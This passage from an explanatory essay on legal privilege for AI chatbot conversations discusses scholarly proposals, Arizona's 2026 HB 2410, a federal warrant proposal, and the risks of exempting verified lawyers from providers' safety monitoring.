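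Robbins would prefer laws that limit how long providers keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, with independent audits, penalties for false promises and court supervision of emergency access. Such laws would protect users from curious employees and advertisers. They would give less protection to a defendant whose prompts prosecutors want, because a judge could still order their disclosure.

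Roth and Wexler take a position between Altman's and Robbins's. They would apply the existing test from *Kovel*, which protects some conversations with people who help a lawyer and client work together. Unlike many commentators, they argue that the client may choose the helper. A client who used a chatbot to organise her records for a meeting with an overworked public defender might qualify, perhaps with a sworn statement from the lawyer, but one who only wanted a second opinion generally wouldn't.

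This test fits existing law better than a new privilege would, and it excludes gratuitous chats. But courts disagree about how necessary the help must be. Some accept "highly useful" help, while others require it to be nearly indispensable, so a client can't be sure whether a prompt will qualify. The test also does little for someone with no lawyer, who would have to rely on work-product protection.

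### Bills in 2026

State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Fryc, 2026). Arizona's HB 2410, *artificial intelligence; privileged communications* (Arizona House of Representatives, 2026), was close to Altman's proposal. Its only operative sentence would have made a person's conversation with an AI privileged if the person would have been entitled to privilege when seeking "the advice from a human professional".

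The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, argued that people need to speak frankly to get good medical or legal advice. He expected judges to work out the details (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). The House passed the bill 53 to 4 on 23 February (Arizona State Senate, 2026, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*). A Senate committee held it on 11 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it as dead from 14 June.

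The bill didn't mention monitoring, so one court could have compared the chat with a private meeting in a lawyer's office and ignored the provider's access, while another could have compared it with a meeting at which a stranger was taking notes. The bill also placed no duty of secrecy on the provider.

EPIC, a privacy organisation, describes a proposed federal law that would, among other things, prevent chatbot companies from giving police access to chat logs without a warrant. That would limit voluntary referrals, so lawmakers would need an emergency exception if they wanted providers to keep reporting imminent attacks. The law wouldn't create a privilege, and it wouldn't have helped the defendant in *Kim*, where prosecutors had a warrant.

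### Misuse and proof of professional status

Lawmakers can grant a privilege, which keeps evidence out of court, without exempting users from monitoring. Under a non-waiver statute, classifiers could still score a lawyer's prompts and block dangerous answers, and the provider could close the account.

An exemption based on professional status would be much riskier, because a law licence is weak evidence of what its holder wants from a particular prompt. In the Baltimore case, the government suspected the lawyer of obstructing its investigation, and his client, also a lawyer, of helping drug dealers launder money.

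Checking the licence isn't simple either, because state bars publish lawyers' names and registration details, which an impostor can copy. A provider could send a code to the address in the bar's records, check identity documents and repeat the check periodically in case the lawyer loses the licence. Alternatively, the bar could issue a digital credential that proves someone is licensed without revealing a name, so that a flag wouldn't immediately identify the firm. The provider would need a way to withdraw the credential after misuse. A firm would also have to vouch for its paralegals and for clients who use its account.

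Some impostors would still get through. Suppose 50 apply and the checks stop 90% of them, leaving five. If protected status switches monitoring off, all five can work unobserved. If protected status only sends their flagged prompts to the separate team, and the classifier catches 90% of misuse, each impostor has a 10% chance of getting a first harmful request past the classifier. The chance of getting two past it is 1% if the results are independent.

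Relying on professional status would also leave out people who have legal protection but no licence, such as Sohyon Warner and Archie Morgan, who represented themselves. A provider could let such users register a pending case by its public docket number, but that would tell the provider who they were and what the case was about. A non-waiver statute avoids this problem because it protects the communication without requiring the provider to know who the user is.
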